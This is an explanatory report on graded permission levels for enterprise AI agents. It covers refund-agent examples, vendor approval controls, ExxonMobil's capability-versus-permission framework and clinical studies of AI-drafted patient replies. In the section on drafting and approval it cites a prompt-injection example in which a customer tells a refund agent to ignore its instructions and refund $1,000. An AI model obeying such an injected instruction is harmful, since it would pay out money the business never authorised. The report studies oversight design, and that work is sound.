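# Permission ladders for enterprise AI agents, from drafting to acting alone

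## The four steps from suggestion to acting alone

An enterprise AI agent is software, built around a large language model, that does work inside a company's own systems. It reads records, writes messages, changes database entries and sometimes moves money. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define agents as systems that can decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* does not count simple chatbots as agents, because the model does not control the steps of the work. Its examples of work that suits an agent include approving customer refunds.

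How limited the supervision should be is for the firm to choose. Firms often hand over authority in steps, and an ordered set of such steps is a permission ladder. The one described here has four:

- **Suggestion step:** the agent recommends and a person does the work.
- **Drafting step:** the agent produces the finished item and a person edits and sends it.
- **Approval step:** the agent carries out the action itself, but only after a person approves it.
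- **Acting alone:** the agent carries out the action with no approval beforehand, within set limits.

Graded scales of automation are older than AI agents. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) adapts its five levels for security teams from the SAE scale for self-driving cars.

### A refund at each step

Suppose a customer receives a cracked $40 kettle from an online shop and writes to ask for a refund. The shop has a support worker on duty and an agent that handles refund requests.

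| Step | Who decides | Who executes | Whose credentials | If the worker does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Worker | Worker | Worker's | No refund |
| Drafting | Worker | Worker, from the agent's draft | Worker's | The draft waits |
| Approval | Worker, yes or no | Agent | Worker's, agent's or a mix | Depends on the timeout setting |
| Acting alone | Agent, within limits | Agent | Usually the agent's own | The refund goes out |

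At the suggestion step, the agent reads the message, looks up the order and tells the worker that a refund seems due, because the kettle arrived six days ago and the shop allows refunds for thirty days. The worker then opens the payment system, enters $40 and writes to the customer. A bad suggestion does harm only if the worker follows it. Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, has a product called auto assist that covers all four steps, so it is useful for checking the definitions. In Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets*, the closest thing to a pure suggestion is a list of manual instructions, which the worker carries out and then ticks off. A company administrator writes the instructions in advance, and the software only chooses when to show them.

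At the drafting step, the agent writes the reply and fills in the refund form with the order number, item, amount and reason. The worker makes any corrections and submits the form, and the payment system records the refund as the worker's. With Zendesk's suggested replies, for example, the worker can rewrite the text freely, and it goes out under the worker's name.

The approval step needs more controls because the agent now has a working connection to the payment system. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes these controls in its developer kit. The developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, and saves the state of the run. After a person approves or rejects the call, the run resumes where it stopped. In an example from Zendesk, the worker accepts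 a suggestion to cancel and refund one item, and auto assist does both in Shopify, the platform that hosts the shop. Fin, an agent from Zendesk's competitor Intercom, pauses for a colleague's decision on a refund and then finishes the job.

Products differ in whose credentials they use to issue an approved refund. Zendesk puts the refund under the worker's name. Microsoft offers a token that combines the agent's identity with the worker's permissions, so the agent can access only what the worker can already access and has consented to. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* allows an agent to have its own tagged key to the payment system. By default, Stripe holds any refund created with such a key until a person approves it, and nobody can approve their own request.

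They differ even more in how they handle unanswered requests. Stripe lets a request expire after 14 days. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit, then a second reviewer or a safe fallback, which typically means blocking the operation. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a manual for agents that work with factory equipment, gives customers a choice to run the action, skip it or cancel it. If the customer sets nothing, the software waits five minutes and then runs the action as if a person had approved it. HiveMQ does tell customers to choose cancellation for high-impact actions such as stopping a production line. Still, a refund agent left on the default would effectively be acting alone after a five-minute delay, because it would pay every customer whose request came up while the worker was at lunch.

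When the agent acts alone, it refunds the customer's $40, and the worker may find out from a log. People made their decision earlier, when they set the limits. Microsoft has these agents sign in with their own identity, and Zendesk logs the action without attributing it to the worker. Somebody still has to answer for the refund. Microsoft's platform has a sponsor role for this, and Zeltser's matrix has a column for the accountable person. The underlying problem is how to tie an agent's action back to a human authorization, and Booth and colleagues list it among the questions on which they want advice.

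Zendesk warns that actions that no longer need approval may run earlier than the written procedure specifies, or before their preconditions are met. In the kettle example, the agent could issue a refund before anyone has checked the order.

### Why drafting and approval differ

A person sees every refund at both of these steps, and the two look much alike in Zendesk, including the Approve button, so they are easy to treat as one step.

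The main difference is that an agent at the drafting step cannot pay anyone. OpenAI's guide gives an example of an attack in which a customer tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. The worst a drafting agent can do in response is show the worker a foolish draft. An agent at the approval step can prepare a payment that goes through once the worker approves it, so the shop's safety depends on someone having set up the approval check properly and on the worker reading the request.

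The worker also has less room to make corrections. Zendesk lets workers edit a suggested reply, but not a suggested action. If the right refund is $34 because the customer used a voucher, a worker can change the amount in a draft, but with an approval request has to either reject it and do the refund some other way or approve the extra $6. On a busy day some will approve it, and the log will show the wrong refund as approved.

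This also affects the evidence. An edited draft shows what the worker thought was wrong and what would have been right, while an approval records only a yes or a no, and a yes takes one click. AWS warns that sending every action to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamping, and that review is a formality if the reviewer sees only the proposed action, without the reasons and data behind it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an even looser form of approval, in which the person approves a whole plan or batch and the AI then works through it. A worker could approve a list of forty refunds this way without checking each one.

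Other ladders make the same distinction. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) has a Draft level, where the agent produces recommendations or drafts and a human executes, and above it a Prepare level, where the agent sets up a structured action and a human approves its submission. That scheme and Zeltser's both put suggestions and drafts on a single rung, which makes some sense because the person does the work either way. Separating them is useful for judging the agent's record, though, because a finished draft can be compared with what the worker actually sent, and a loose recommendation usually can't.

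In an article for SANS, a security training organization, Zeltser considers the move from approval to acting within limits the largest step, because only then can the AI act without a person approving each action. That does seem to be the largest increase in the AI's authority, but the move from drafting to approval is easier to make without noticing.

### Permission for each kind of action

So far the refund agent has stood on one step at a time. In practice it would stand on several. Even at the suggestion step it had already looked up the order without asking anyone, which means it was acting alone on lookups while it only made suggestions about refunds. A sensible arrangement for the shop might be:

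- look up orders: acting alone
- reply to customers: drafting step
- pay refunds: approval step
- close a customer's account: suggestion step

Zeltser sorts actions into five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each its own level, because mistakes in them do different kinds of harm. A wrong read changes nothing but may expose data. Nobody can unsend a message, and an agent can spend a budget before anyone notices. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, written for software teams, has three classes (read, write and delete) and lets an administrator set each tool to run freely, ask first or never run. In a Microsoft product that manages cloud services, the customer chooses between review and autonomous mode for each trigger or scheduled task, and there is no setting for the agent as a whole. It is therefore usually more useful to ask what an agent can do alone than whether it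 is autonomous.

An action's class can also change. Zeltser's example is an agent that deletes phishing emails. If it moves them to a recoverable quarantine instead, an administrator can restore a legitimate message, and the agent can safely do more without asking. The shop could similarly try holding each refund for an hour before sending the money.

Limits can also allow one kind of action only up to a set amount. A value cap is the most money an agent may commit in one action or in total over a period, such as $50 per refund. A volume cap is the most actions it may take in a period, such as 100 refunds a day. With both of these example caps, the agent can refund at most $5,000 a day, provided that the payment system enforces the caps and the agent cannot change them.

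Promotion moves an agent up a step for one kind of action, and demotion moves it down. Zeltser proposes that every grant of autonomy expire on a set date and be reconsidered after a significant change of model, since the agent earned that autonomy with the old model. In his example, the phishing agent is demoted if it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter.

### The five user roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out the best-known scale for AI agents, which defines five levels by the user's role rather than the agent's. An operator plans and makes the decisions, calling on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets something it cannot resolve alone, such as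 a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval. An observer can only watch the logs and use an emergency off-switch.

The ends of the two scales match fairly well. When the agent only suggests, the worker is an operator. When it drafts, the worker is still mostly an operator but also partly a collaborator, since the worker reshapes what the agent made. If an agent issues refunds up to $50 alone and asks about larger ones, the person overseeing it is an approver for the large refunds and close to an observer for the small ones. However, the shop can still change the limits or demote the agent, which is more control than Feng and colleagues give an observer. The consultant has no real counterpart on the ladder, because that role suits long tasks that someone steers along the way, and a refund is over too quickly.

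The approval step doesn't match a single level on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, because that scale measures how much a user takes part in a whole task, while a permission ladder measures authority over one kind of action. The step could fit the fourth level, where the user is an approver. It could also fit the lowest level, where an agent may propose actions and wait for the user to approve them, according to the version of the essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An agent that asks before every refund could therefore sit near the bottom of the scale or near the top, depending on how much of the surrounding work it plans for itself.

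They agree on the more basic point that autonomy is a design decision and does not follow from capability. A company can require a very capable agent to ask before each step, or let a less capable one run alone on a narrow job. ExxonMobil's framework, *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), even rates capability and autonomy on separate scales.

Products already on sale reach the highest level. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the five levels in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* to rate 30 widely used agents, 13 of them enterprise platforms, as they stood at the end of 2025. Once deployed, the enterprise agents often ran at the third to fifth levels, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. HubSpot's platform requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. For three of the enterprise platforms, including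 HubSpot's, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent, which is the one control that even an observer is supposed to have.

### What would justify a promotion

Deciding when an agent should move up a step is harder than describing the steps. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) points out that existing scales describe the levels, and it aims to supply the conditions for moving between them. Vendors give little advice on this. OpenAI's guide recommends human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent's reliability grows, but gives no way to measure that confidence. Zendesk's measure is the acceptance rate, the share of suggested actions that support workers accept. The company recommends dropping approval for actions with a high rate, but keeping it for refunds because they change data.

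A shop whose workers accept 98 of every 100 suggested refunds could follow either piece of advice. The agent might be right nearly every time, or tired workers might be clicking Approve on whatever comes up. The shop can't tell which from the acceptance rate alone, so it needs other evidence to decide whether to move the agent up a step.

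## ExxonMobil: separating what an agent can do from what it may do

ExxonMobil has a written procedure for deciding how much authority an agent gets. *Separating Capability from Permission*, published by six of its staff in July 2026, describes the procedure and two agents that the company runs under it. ExxonMobil already had a review process for AI projects, with a risk questionnaire, trained risk advisors and a project-tracking dashboard. That process had worked for two years on conventional machine learning and generative AI, but it had no definition of an agent and no method for deciding how independently one should work.

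ExxonMobil rates each system separately on what it can do and what the company lets it do. The distinction comes from ordinary employment, where an engineer may be able to shut down a pump but still need a manager's signature to do it.

### The five allowed levels

| Level | Human role | What the agent may do | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Run one bounded task when a person calls it | A local mistake, which the same person corrects |
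| A2 | Instructions on | Recommend, analyze or propose steps | Bad advice that makes a human decision worse |
| A3 | Eyes on | Carry out multi-step tasks under supervision | An unwanted action |
| A4 | Mind on | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, with no approval of single actions | An error in the design or the instructions |
| A5 | Mind off | Run an operation under policies that people authorized beforehand | A gap in governance or accountability |

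A2 covers both the suggestion step and the drafting step, since people carry out everything the agent proposes. A4 corresponds to acting alone within set limits. A5 goes further, because people write the policies for a whole operation and then stop supervising it.

The order of the two lowest levels is slightly odd, because an A1 agent may execute a small task when someone calls it, while an A2 agent may only advise. It makes more sense as a measure of how far a mistake can spread. A mistake at A1 stays within one call, but bad advice at A2 can distort a much larger decision.

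A3 is the hardest level to match to the permission ladder. As written, the rule for A3 is met if a person approves the action, if the action is reversible, or if some safeguard limits the damage from an unapproved action. A refund agent that waits for a worker's approval would be at A3, and so would one that refunds immediately but lets the shop cancel the transfer within an hour. On the permission ladder, the first agent is at the approval step and the second is acting alone. Zeltser considers the move between those steps the largest of all, but A3 covers both. A manager who hears that an agent is at A3 still has to ask whether anyone sees its actions before they take effect.

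### The five capability levels and the ceiling

| Level | What the system can do | Comparable role | Highest allowed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Recognize patterns or reason simply when called | Model or tool | A1 |
| C2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Advisor or assistant | A2 |
| C3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that people define | Junior operator | A3 |
| C4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Senior operator | A4 |
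| C5 | Monitor, adapt and run an entire operation | Plant manager | A5 |

The ExxonMobil team gives examples of each level. A time-series model that forecasts a market is C1. An agent that calls such a model, adds an analysis of market sentiment and reasons over the company's internal knowledge is C2. A C3 agent can analyze a particular dataset on request. A request for a whole market report needs a C4 agent, which has to find the data and then write and revise the text. The team considers it debatable how many existing systems reach C5.

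The rule in the last column connects the two scales: an agent's allowed level can't be numbered higher than its capability level. A C3 system may run at A1, A2 or A3, but not at A4. Within that limit, the company decides on other grounds. This is useful when a vendor releases a better model that lifts an agent from C3 to C4. A4 becomes possible, but the agent stays at its old level until someone has reviewed the risk.

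The ceiling fits some simple systems badly. A fraud filter that blocks a card payment whenever a score passes a threshold is a pattern-recognition model, so it would be rated C1 and limited to A1, where software acts only when a person calls it. Banks have let such filters act alone for years because the task is narrow, but the capability scale measures breadth and so rates them low. This may not matter much at ExxonMobil, because the framework is meant for agents, but a company that applied the table to all its automation would soon have this problem.

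### How a review reaches a decision

A review goes through these steps:

1. The reviewers rate the capability of the whole system, which sets the highest level they may consider.
2. They look at the possible impact, whether people can undo the agent's actions, who would answer for a failure and what safeguards exist.
3. They ask whether the risk is acceptable at the level under consideration, using the company's existing questionnaire. If it is, the agent may run at that level.
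4. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. The process ends at A1, where the risk is acceptable for most applications because people keep full control. If the risk is too high even there, the company does not deploy the system and the developers have to redesign it.

Reversibility matters most around A3. The team's example of a reversible action is a coding agent committing changes to a source-control repository, which keeps the earlier versions. An agent that sends control commands to a chemical process takes irreversible actions, because nobody can undo a reaction. At A4 the agent may take irreversible actions without asking, so people have to prevent mistakes beforehand through the goal and constraints they set.

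Accountability sets a second limit on an agent's level. However capable an agent is, it should not run at a level that requires more accountability than the organization is prepared to accept. The likely source of a failure also changes at higher levels. At A1, the person who called the agent can see the error and fix it. At A4, no one watches each step, so a failure more often traces back to whoever specified the goal and the guardrails. The organization itself answers for an A5 agent because it delegated the authority.

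The procedure depends on the third step, but the framework includes little guidance on it. ExxonMobil uses its own questionnaire, and the team advises other companies to use their existing risk assessment or create one. Two companies could follow the same flowchart with the same agent and reach different levels because they have different ideas of acceptable risk.

### The data engineering agent

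The more detailed of the two examples is an agent that repairs data gaps on a large platform. The platform brings in live sensor readings from drilling, which the company uses to monitor operations. A user asks the agent in ordinary language to find and fix gaps, and a supervisor agent divides the work among specialized agents. One finds the gap, another reads the job logs to work out the cause, and a third starts a backfill, a job that loads the missing data. Each specialized agent reasons for only three or four steps at a time, because language models become less reliable over longer chains of reasoning.

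The ExxonMobil team rates each specialized agent at C3 but the system at C4, because the agents together turn a broad goal into a plan and carry it out. A company that rated only the individual agents would have underestimated what the system can do. The system does not reach C5 because it does not continuously monitor itself and adapt.

The ceiling is therefore A4, but ExxonMobil runs the agent at A3 because a backfill without oversight can corrupt other data pipelines that depend on the platform, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste a great deal of computing power. At A3, a human supervisor monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them. At A4, the agent would run open-ended repairs unsupervised, and the company was not prepared to delegate that much on a platform its production work depends on.

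The team also explains that the agent can go as high as A3 because people can check its output against the true data, its chains of reasoning are short, and its repairs are reversible. The software passes the user's identity through the supervisor agent to each tool, limits how many times the agents can loop, and keeps a record that nobody can alter.

These reasons conflict somewhat. The repairs count as reversible, but one of the dangers is damage that nobody notices, and people can only reverse damage they have found. If a faulty backfill feeds wrong readings into a report and an engineer acts on it a week later, restoring the old data won't undo the engineer's decision. Comparing the data with the true readings is probably the more important safeguard, because that is how someone would find the damage.

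ExxonMobil's other agent does not meet these conditions. It helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from unconventional oil and gas operations. It searches databases and procedures, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. The team rates it C3, but the company holds it at A2, where it only advises, because there is no external truth to check its conclusions against, they often depend on an engineer's judgment, and no one can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is installed down a well. Some of its workflows may move toward A3 later if they are bounded and reversible and software can check the results reliably.

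Both agents run one level below their ceiling, but the team accepts that a system may run at its ceiling when the company understands and manages the risks well.

### No numbers for a promotion

*Separating Capability from Permission* describes how the data agent could have been promoted. A company could start it at A2, build confidence, improve its ability to roll back changes, and then advance it to A3. It could also return the agent to A2 if conditions changed. But the team does not define confidence or set a minimum number of repairs, a maximum error rate or a trial period, and it does not specify what would trigger a demotion.

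There are no results from the deployed agents either. Another company could judge whether A3 was a cautious or a generous choice if it knew how many backfills the data agent proposed, how many the supervisors rejected, and how many approved ones they later had to reverse. The argument for keeping the advisory agent at A2 is that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation, but nobody reports how often the engineers do.

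The team also gives no figure for the data agent's loop limit and describes no cap on the volume of backfills or on computing costs. Supervisors approve "consequential" actions, but the example does not specify which actions count as consequential. That boundary probably matters more to someone operating the agent than the label A3.

The team also has not shown that reviewers agree with each other. One of its design principles is that different reviewers should reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but it leaves studying how their judgments vary to future work. This would be fairly easy to test, since two groups could rate the same twenty systems separately and compare the results.

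These gaps matter less if the framework is only meant to stop a company from treating a capable agent as an authorized one, which it does well. It also requires the company to give a reason for each level, and the reasons for the two agents are specific enough to dispute. A company that wants to know when to promote an agent will need more than this framework.

### Do most agents stay at A1 to A3?

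The ExxonMobil team expects most real-world applications to run at A1 to A3 but does not count how many of the company's own systems are at each level. No large survey has used these levels, so the available evidence is indirect.

The closest evidence on how companies build their agents comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It reports a survey of 306 people who build agents and analyzes the answers of the 86 whose systems were in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and 60 people answered the one about how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes. Of those 60, 68% said at most ten steps, including 47% who said fewer than five.

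This fits the ExxonMobil team's expectation, but a step count does not measure authority. A refund agent could look up an order, check the policy and send the money in three steps, while a research agent could read two hundred documents and change nothing. It also matters whether the person at the end of those steps is approving a payment or just asking another question.

The 20 interviews in the same study give more detail on authority. One team's agent wrote bug reports for engineers and could not modify the production system. Another team's agent recommended actions that engineers then carried out. Some agents could write changes, but only in an isolated environment where automatic checks ran before anything reached production. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and only one let its agent explore freely, also in isolation. Most of these arrangements would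 be A2 or A3 at ExxonMobil. The teams gave a similar reason for their limits, saying they deliberately gave up some capability to keep the system controllable.

Some of the teams had a practice that could supply part of the evidence ExxonMobil lacks. A second language model scored its confidence in each of the agent's outputs, and experts reviewed the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is the useful part for deciding whether to promote the agent, because it estimates how often the agent is wrong on work that would otherwise go unchecked.

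Pan and colleagues recruited largely through events at Berkeley and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating their figures as fixed rates for the industry. The study is a year old, and the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which newer models have replaced. A company that set a ten-step limit because of those models' reliability may have raised it.

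More recent figures come from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that surveys senior leaders at large US companies every quarter. *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reported that, in results KPMG released in October, the share of technology-sector leaders who had identified high-risk uses where autonomous decisions are barred rose from 22% to 67% in a single quarter. The increase has attracted attention as a sign that companies are tightening control.

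The rise looks less impressive next to an earlier result. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026) found that 64% of technology leaders had already identified such uses. The figures for the first three quarters of 2026 would then be 64%, 22% and 67%, so the latest is roughly back to where the year began. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q2 2026* (2026) surveyed only 100 technology leaders, but chance would usually move a result from a sample that size by only about ten points. Large companies also seem unlikely to have dropped their bans in the spring and restored them by the autumn. A change in the question or in who answered it seems a more likely explanation.

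Across all industries the share changed much less, rising from 43% in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026) to 49% in the third quarter, when KPMG described these companies as having "defined high-risk scenarios where autonomous AI decision-making is prohibited". KPMG's second-quarter sample was about 200, and with a sample that size a six-point rise could be chance.

That wording also limits the figure as evidence about A1 to A3, because the figure counts companies that have a list of forbidden uses. A company would count as a yes if it banned autonomous hiring decisions but let five hundred other agents act alone. One that requires approval for everything might count as a no because it never needed a list.

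In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2 2026* (2026), 52% of 204 leaders chose an approach in which a person validates the agent's outputs but does not oversee each action. At ExxonMobil, such an agent could be at A3 if its actions were reversible, but otherwise it would be closer to A4. The expectation that most applications stay at A3 or below is therefore plausible, but in large part because A3 is so broad. Staufer and colleagues found that some enterprise products already run with less supervision than A3 involves.

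The same KPMG survey asked what leads people to override an AI output. Only 29% of leaders named a predefined risk threshold, while 33% said overrides happen case by case without formal criteria. ExxonMobil is therefore not unusual in having levels without numbers attached.

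## Reply drafts for doctors: what acceptance and edit rates show

The most detailed public figures on the drafting step come from hospitals. Patients message their doctors through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical records, and since 2023 some hospitals have used a language model to draft the replies. The doctor sees the draft next to the patient's message and can start from it or from a blank page. No reply goes out until the doctor sends it. The records software logs the doctor's clicks and keeps both the draft and the sent reply, so researchers can check what doctors did with thousands of drafts.

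### The measures and their denominators

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 drafts in a month. Doctors start from 300 of them and write the other 700 replies themselves. They send 180 of the 300 unchanged and edit the other 120.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, out of all drafts | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Edit rate, out of used drafts | 120 / 300 | 40% |
| Sent unchanged, out of used drafts | 180 / 300 | 60% |
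| Sent unchanged, out of all drafts | 180 / 1,000 | 18% |

Doctors send 18% of all drafts unchanged, and this is the figure to look at when deciding whether to promote an agent to the approval step. Reviewers at that step can't make edits, so they would have to reject the other 82%, which doctors either edited or didn't use. A vendor could truthfully report that doctors send 60% of the drafts they use unchanged, but that figure leaves out the drafts they don't use.

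Researchers also measure how long the reply took and how much text the doctor changed, usually by counting the words that the draft and the sent reply share. Timing has to start when the doctor opens the message, because starting at the first keystroke leaves out the time spent reading the draft.

Missing records can distort any of these rates. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2026 study of AI-drafted visit notes, had the vendor's edit measure for only 960 of 7,545 notes. Doctors left 143 of those 960 (15%) unedited, but that rate applies to the full set only if the notes without the measure are similar to those with it.

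### The first field studies

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. Epic, which supplies Stanford's records software, had connected that software to GPT-4, which drafted each reply from the patient's message, a few facts from the record and the last clinic note.

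Later studies quote a mean use rate of 20%. This figure averages the clinicians' individual rates, so someone who used one of two drafts counts as much as a nurse who had two hundred. The average clinician used 8.6 of 59.4 available drafts, so the share of drafts used was lower, at 14.5%. The share of all replies that used a draft was 10.8%, since a quarter of the messages never got one. The gap between the mean rate and the share of drafts used is widest among the doctors and advanced practitioners in gastroenterology. Their mean rate was 24%, but they used an average of 1.1 of 12.9 drafts, or under 9%.

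Use also varied by job. Average use was 44% among the eight pharmacists and 11% among the four primary care nurses, though with groups this small, much of the difference could be chance. Clinicians spent about as much time on replies as before. They reported less mental load and exhaustion, but fewer than half completed both surveys and there was no control group.

The UC San Diego study had a better comparison. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024), Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and used 70 colleagues without drafts as a further control group. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 22% and reply length by 18%. Writing time fell by 6%, but this could be due to chance, so the study did not show that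 drafts saved time.

Other early pilots had similar rates of use. In *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found 23 studies, seven of them in live records systems, and put average use in the pilots at 20% or lower. In a pilot by English and colleagues, clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In one by Afshar and colleagues, they used 17.5% of drafts and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both percentages are shares of all drafts, clinicians made little or no change to about 15% of the drafts they used.

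Use in the Afshar pilot later rose to 35.8%. By then 17 nurses had joined the original 27 doctors, so the increase may be due as much to the new users as to better drafts. A company that adds a keen team halfway through a trial would see a similar rise.

### A click on the draft button

At Stanford, a draft counted as "used" if the clinician clicked the button to start with it, even if they then deleted every word. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, compared drafts with the replies sent at a Dutch university hospital, where 100 clinicians sent 919 replies in 16 weeks of 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 529 cases (58%), a much higher share than at Stanford. But the sent reply matched at least 10% of the draft in only 227 of those cases, or 43% of the drafts they started from and 25% of all replies.

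Even the 25% figure is rough, because it depends on how the software counts shared words. The typical reply below the 10% cut-off matched 1% of the draft on the measure used to set the cut-off, but 58% on the study's other measure. Some doctors who sent these replies probably kept more of the draft than the cut-off suggests.

The Dutch study also helps explain why drafts saved so little time. Doctors who kept a good part of the draft typically spent 53 seconds before starting to write, compared with 34 seconds for a blank reply. They then wrote for 74 seconds instead of 88. The total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

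Departments varied even more than the clinicians at Stanford did. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%, though the hospital gave every department the same prompts. A hospital-wide rate of 58% would be a poor basis for deciding whether to give the agent more permissions in either department.

These pilots used models that newer ones have long since replaced, so their rates don't predict how current models will perform. The rates still match the wider literature. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, published in May 2026, covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that adoption was low in live pilots and that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them.

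Acceptance rates can be far higher outside a working inbox. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) gave nine eye surgeons in India 144 common questions about cataract surgery. When the surgeons could edit a GPT-4o draft directly, they left 110 of the 144 answers (76%) unchanged. The questions were general enough to answer in a leaflet, and there was no individual patient whose history might make an answer wrong. The surgeons also had no button for a blank reply.

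Doctors took 28 seconds per answer with a draft and 52 seconds from scratch. Drafted answers that they edited took 50 seconds on average, so nearly all of the saving came from drafts they left unchanged. This gives busy reviewers a reason not to edit, which makes the edit rate a less reliable measure of quality.

### What an edit can mean

Sharma and colleagues sorted the surgeons' edits by purpose, including those they made by giving the model instructions:

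- 63 deletions of unnecessary detail
- 43 additions of missing or local information
- 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous statements
- 9 changes to wording or structure

About one edit in five corrected something, and the largest group of edits just made the answer shorter. In one correction, the patient had asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during the operation. The draft began with "No", and the surgeon rewrote that first sentence to explain that some steps do involve needles. Software that counts shared words would treat this correction like any other rewritten sentence.

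The San Diego replies have the same problem. One draft said the doctor could prescribe the dose the pharmacy had in stock, but recommended an appointment first. The doctor kept the remarks about the holiday weekend and a trip to Thailand, but replaced the offer to prescribe with a concern that the dose was rather high and a question about side effects. Much of the text stayed the same, but the medical content changed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) makes this objection to text-similarity scores for visit notes, because a score for the whole note does not show which content changed.

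Doctors sometimes edit a draft to add information the model could not have known or a question it did not ask. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared models' drafts with clinicians' replies at a rural US health system. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and proposed treatment in 19%. Models without special prompting or training asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts and proposed treatment in 82%. A doctor who replaces a treatment plan with a question has made a serious edit, even if every fact in the draft was correct.

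Other edits reflect the editor's habits. In the study of visit notes, one doctor changed an average of 2% of the words and another 69%. In the simulated consultations of *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising doctors often edited the AI's notes, but an independent panel found no significant improvement in the quality of care from the edits. The same doctors accepted the AI's messages to patients, with or without edits, in 93% of cases.

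An unedited sentence also doesn't prove that the doctor agreed with it. One of the Indian surgeons left in advice to wait one week before washing the hair because the draft was "not completely wrong", though he would have said two weeks. Edit rates don't capture such disagreements or the errors that reviewers miss.

### What unedited drafts would have risked

Few studies examine what would happen if drafts were sent unedited, which is the relevant case for acting alone. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) did so in a Boston study, *The effect of using a large language model*, with 100 invented messages from cancer patients. GPT-4 drafted the replies, and six radiation oncologists assessed and edited them. Two doctors assessed some of the drafts, which made 156 assessments in all. In 11 (7.1%), the doctor judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%),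 a risk of death.

Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey the urgency, though their medical facts were usually correct. A draft could describe a symptom accurately and still lead a patient who should have gone to hospital to stay home.

At 7%, a clinic that let the agent send 1,000 replies a month would send about 70 that a doctor considered dangerous. The rate for an ordinary inbox is probably lower, since these questions were all from people with cancer asking about symptoms, and current models are much better than GPT-4 was in 2023. But in 77% of their assessments, the same doctors said the drafts made them more efficient. An acceptance rate mainly reflects the helpful drafts, so it can be high even when a few drafts are dangerous.

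The doctors edited the drafts lightly. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also closer in content to the original drafts than to the replies doctors wrote unaided. Agreement between doctors rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of that may be a real gain in consistency, but Chen and colleagues suspect that doctors adopted the drafts' assessments in place of their own. If so, a low edit rate partly measures how much the draft influenced the doctor reviewing it.

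Some evidence also favors the drafts. Other doctors rated the Indian surgeons' answers without knowing how they were produced. They flagged as harmful 14 of the 144 answers the surgeons wrote from scratch and 7 of the 144 they gave when they had drafts to edit. A hospital that refused all drafts because some contain errors would still have the errors doctors make when they type in a hurry.

### Weighting edits by severity and message type

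An edit rate counts a deleted greeting and a corrected dose equally. A better score weights each edit by the harm it prevented. Suppose a hospital gives 0 points for changing wording, 1 for adding missing context and 50 for correcting a dangerous error, and then looks at 100 used drafts of two types.

| | Refill requests | New symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of wording (0 points) | 55 | 8 |
| Missing context (1 point) | 5 | 10 |
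| Dangerous errors (50 points) | 0 | 2 |
| Edit rate | 60% | 20% |
| Weighted score | 5 | 110 |

The agent looks three times better at answering questions about new symptoms than the other type when measured by edit rate, but worse when measured by the weighted score. The edit rate for both types combined is 40%, which doesn't match the rate for either one.

Two hospitals could reasonably choose different weights. A weighted average also lets many harmless drafts offset a dangerous one. It is safer to count dangerous errors separately and set a limit on them that applies however many drafts are good. A promotion rule based on correction rates needs the same precaution.

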